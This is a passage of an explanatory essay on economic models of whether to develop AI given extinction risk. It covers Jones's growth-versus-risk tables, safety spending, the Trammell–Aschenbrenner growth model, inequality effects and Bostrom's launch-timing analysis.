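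Under log utility, the value of a year of life is also 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, after 40 years of AI have raised consumption to 55 times today's level. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. At η = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Jones gives the results for η = 1, 2 and 3, and the other rows come from the same formula.

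| η | Consumption when AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 837 | 67 | 49% |
| 1 (log) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 3.8 | 13 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, where the answer changes most. Freeman and Groom's 1.25 for British policy implies a 13% chance of extinction here, while the 0.95 in Nordhaus's latest climate model implies 49%. At η = 0.9, AI should never be stopped, because expected utility keeps rising slowly even as the chance that anyone is alive falls towards zero.

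The value of life matters about as much. If a year of life were worth five years of consumption instead of six, log utility would allow 50 years of AI, with a 39% risk of extinction. If it were worth four, log utility would allow ten years of AI even at the 2% yearly risk.

### Why a ceiling matters

Suppose the 55-fold rise in consumption came in a single gamble. Under log utility, it would raise survivors' utility from 6 to 10, so a planner should accept up to a 40% chance of extinction. At η = 2, it would raise utility from 6 to 6.98, which justifies a risk of up to 14%. Infinite consumption would barely increase the acceptable risk, because utility at η = 2 can never exceed 7.

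Log utility has no upper limit, so it justifies taking any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. This is Menger's objection with extinction as the losing outcome. Jones finds the conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of η above 1. Many people will share that reaction, but it is a moral judgement about a gamble, not a measurement of how much people benefit from money. One could also use log utility for ordinary incomes and cap utility at some higher income.

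A second model by Jones assumes growth of 2% a year without AI and treats extinction as a one-time risk at launch. It also considers a case where AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
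|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At η = 2, infinite consumption now justifies only half the 14% risk it did before, because ordinary growth would close half the gap to the ceiling anyway. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Tom Houlden, 2024) extends the first model to include growth without AI, and likewise finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. At 2% a year, consumption would rise 55-fold in about 200 years without AI, so AI would mainly make that gain arrive sooner.

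Longer lives change the answer because the limit on the benefit of extra consumption doesn't apply to them. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year, and half of that is for deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5%, which makes the whole future a third more valuable. That gain would justify a 25% chance of losing everything, even if nobody became any richer, and it accounts for nearly all of the 26.9% in the bottom row.

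### Counting future people

The first model includes future generations, but they don't affect when to stop. A larger or longer future multiplies the gains from growth and the loss from extinction equally, so its size cancels out.

In the second model, the weight given to the future no longer cancels out. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable extinction risk in exchange for infinite consumption at η = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears. Later generations would be rich even without AI, so the extra growth would benefit them little, but they would lose everything if humanity went extinct. Yet if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

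This reversal depends on how the model counts people. It adds up everyone's utility and holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that endless population growth isn't essential, using an example in which the number of births each year is constant. Doubling life expectancy then eventually doubles the population, and someone who adds up utilities without discounting should accept a 50% risk. Someone who cares about the lives people lead, but not about how many people there are, has no reason to follow either calculation.

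The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tried several ways of valuing population, assuming that AI would raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. Adding up everyone's utility justified a 52% risk of extinction, taking the logarithm of population justified 36%, and using a curve on which extra people soon add almost nothing justified 8%. The 36% isn't reliable, because harsimony sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the present population is worth no more than extinction. Measuring population in other units would change the result. The constant that makes life better than death matters here too.

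Jones also acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse. Anyone who does should accept less risk than these tables allow.

### Paying to reduce the danger

Both models treat the risk as fixed, although spending on safety might lower it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making AI safer.

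If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the average American produces in a year. Jones's main case has a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If only the interests of people alive today count, the best policy with η = 2 is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Counting one future generation of the same size raises this to 29.5%.

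Some assumptions justify spending nothing, such as an initial risk of only 0.1% or a risk that spending can reduce by at most a tenth. Jones ran ten million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range for how well spending works. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. A 1% risk is also low by the field's standards. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

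Replacing η = 2 with the logarithm in Jones's equation raises the main result only from 15.8% to about 18%, and η = 3 lowers it to about 14%. Curvature matters much less here than in the decision about whether to use AI, and it works in the opposite direction. The dollar value of a life is fixed, so η affects only how painful it is to give up consumption, and at a higher η people mind a large cut more. A planner with log utility still cares about extinction, but accepts high risks in the first model because becoming 55 times as rich is so valuable. Safety spending doesn't offer a comparable gain.

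The case for such spending therefore doesn't require settling the value of η or giving great weight to the distant future. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes in general. It is much less certain how effective the spending would be.

### Richer societies and safety

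If people value their lives more as they get richer, growth could eventually make the world safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a society whose technology gets more dangerous as it advances, but which can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. At first people are so poor that they adopt every new technology in full, and risk rises. Later they start giving up consumption for safety, and risk falls if η is high enough.

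Whether it falls fast enough depends on η. Let V be the value of civilisation's future, p the yearly risk and β the percentage by which risk rises when people consume 1% more of what technology allows. At the best policy, the gain from consuming slightly more equals the harm from the extra risk:

c^(1−η) = β × p × V.

If η is above 1, then as people get richer, V approaches a ceiling and the left side shrinks towards zero. The yearly risk must also shrink, fast enough that the total risk over all future time is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, where η is 1.5 and the present risk is about 0.1% a year, humanity has a 65% chance of survival.

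Under log utility, the left side is always 1. Steady growth adds the same amount to log consumption every year, so V grows in proportion to time and risk falls only as one over time. At that rate, extinction is eventually certain, even though society follows the policy that log utility recommends. With the other numbers from the same example, the yearly risk eventually comes close to one divided by the number of years elapsed. The chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 10,000 is then about one in ten, as is the chance of surviving from year 10,000 to year 100,000.

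Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when η is above 1, faster progress makes long-run survival more likely because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. In their example, a sudden ten-year leap forward adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival. In a revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they say that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

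This doesn't contradict Jones, who assumes that life is safe once AI development stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that existing technology stays dangerous, so stopping would eventually be fatal. If the danger comes from inventing something new, as in Jones's model, they agree that speeding up has an ambiguous effect. Their optimism also requires a society that responds sensibly to risk, and a technology race between companies or countries may leave it little choice.

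### Incomes nobody has studied

Fifty-five times average American consumption is $2.2 million a year per person, and happiness surveys can't establish the shape of the utility curve even above $500,000. If utility is logarithmic up to ten times today's average consumption, or $400,000, and flat above that, even infinite consumption would justify at most a 28% risk of extinction. If the curve flattens at $4 million instead, the maximum rises to 43%. No survey can distinguish these two curves from each other or from a logarithm that rises forever.

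With purely logarithmic utility, making AI safer strangely raises the total chance of extinction, because it becomes optimal to run AI for longer. Reducing the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% extends the optimal run from 40 years to 140 and raises the total risk from 33% to 50%. As the yearly risk falls further, the total approaches 63%. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, AI would run for 940 years and multiply consumption by a 41-digit number. At η = 2, however, reducing the yearly risk to 0.1% lowers the total risk from 4% to under 3%.

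Gains as large as 55-fold have some precedent. Jones notes that Americans are now about 50 times as rich as people in the least developed countries, and that American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. These comparisons make it unreasonable to assume that people would have no use for the extra money, but they are evidence about escaping poverty, not about multiplying an income of $40,000.

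A steeper utility curve undervalues the lives of the poor. With Jones's constants, it implies that life is worse than death below about $5,700 a year at η = 2 and below $11,100 at η = 3. A large part of humanity lives on less and doesn't consider life worse than death. Under log utility, the threshold is about $100. One isoelastic curve with one constant therefore can't give both caution about gambles at high incomes and a sensible value for poor people's lives.

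### Who gets the growth

Jones's first model gives everyone the same consumption, but in reality consumption varies, and a poorer person should accept more danger for the same growth. Under log utility, someone with a tenth of average American consumption would value a year of life at 3.7 times their annual consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, an American with average consumption should stop AI at once, while this person should want 13 more years of it and accept a 23% chance of extinction, even though either choice would apply to both of them.

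The gains may also be shared unequally. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) warn in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that a narrow group could receive most of them. In a model from Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), some workers' wages fall while total output rises. If AI raised average consumption 55-fold but all the growth went to a tenth of the population, the largest extinction risk worth taking in a single gamble would be much lower than if everyone's consumption rose 55-fold.

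| | Everyone gains equally | A tenth of people gain |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 (log) | 40% | 9.5% |
| η = 2 | 14% | 1.6% |

Under log utility, sharing the gains raises the acceptable risk about fourfold. This is a larger effect than switching from η = 2 to log utility has when everyone gains equally. A planner who looks only at average consumption will therefore accept far too much risk.

Two models from 2026 show how η affects people's willingness to accept AI even when there is no risk of extinction. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a household with isoelastic utility can block AI by permanently giving up a fixed share of its consumption. If η exceeds a threshold, the household blocks AI even when the owners of AI would gain more than the household loses. Suppose, for example, that AI has an even chance of tripling a household's consumption or cutting it by 60%. Average consumption rises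 by 70%. With log utility, the gamble is as good as a sure gain of 10%, so the household accepts. At η = 2, it is as bad as a sure loss of 29%, so the household should be willing to give up as much as 29% of its consumption to block AI. The threshold in this example is just under 1.2.

Insurance removes the conflict in the model. If the household can buy assets that pay out when AI displaces it, and blocking AI is cheap enough, it never blocks AI whose total gains exceed its losses. Redistribution could have the same effect, which is a reason to arrange it before people have to decide whether to accept AI.

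*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) describes technology that raises both average income and inequality. A worker consumes e^(ky + b), where k is the level of technology and y differs between workers, with an average of μ and a variance of σ². For people who don't yet know their own y, expected utility always rises with technology if η is below 1. If η is above 1, it peaks when

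k = μ / ((η − 1) × σ²)

and then falls, although average income keeps growing. Under log utility, the expected value of ky + b is just kμ + b, which rises without end as long as μ is positive. Raising η from 1.5 to 2 halves the best level of technology. The logarithm is therefore the boundary case, and someone with log utility would accept any amount of inequality that came with this kind of growth.

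### Diminishing returns to years of life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves consumption mostly aside and asks what superintelligent AI would do for the lifespans of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If AI cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below

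1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

That calculation values the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. He therefore applies an isoelastic curve to years of life, adjusted for their quality, and sets η for those years at 0.26, based on studies of people's choices about health. This number does not measure the value of money. The table applies Bostrom's assumptions to a choice between launching now and never launching.

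| | Every year counts equally | η = 0.26 for years of life |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97% | 93% |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 35% |
| 3% discount, life twice as good after launch | 72% | 61% |

Discounting lowers the acceptable risk far more than curvature does, because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future. A log curve for years of life would rule out any risk of immediate death, just as a log curve for money rules out any risk of ending with nothing. People with log utility accept large risks in Jones's model because it gives death a finite value.

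Launching can also be delayed, and Bostrom mostly studies how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In the simplest version, without discounting, the best time to launch is when waiting a little longer would reduce the risk from AI only as much as it would raise the chance of dying before launch. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that point comes when the risk is about 19%. Starting from 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years. Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive once researchers can study the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

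The best timing differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch. So should prioritarians. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. Some of them would die during a delay, whereas later generations could still enjoy the benefits of a safer launch. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.
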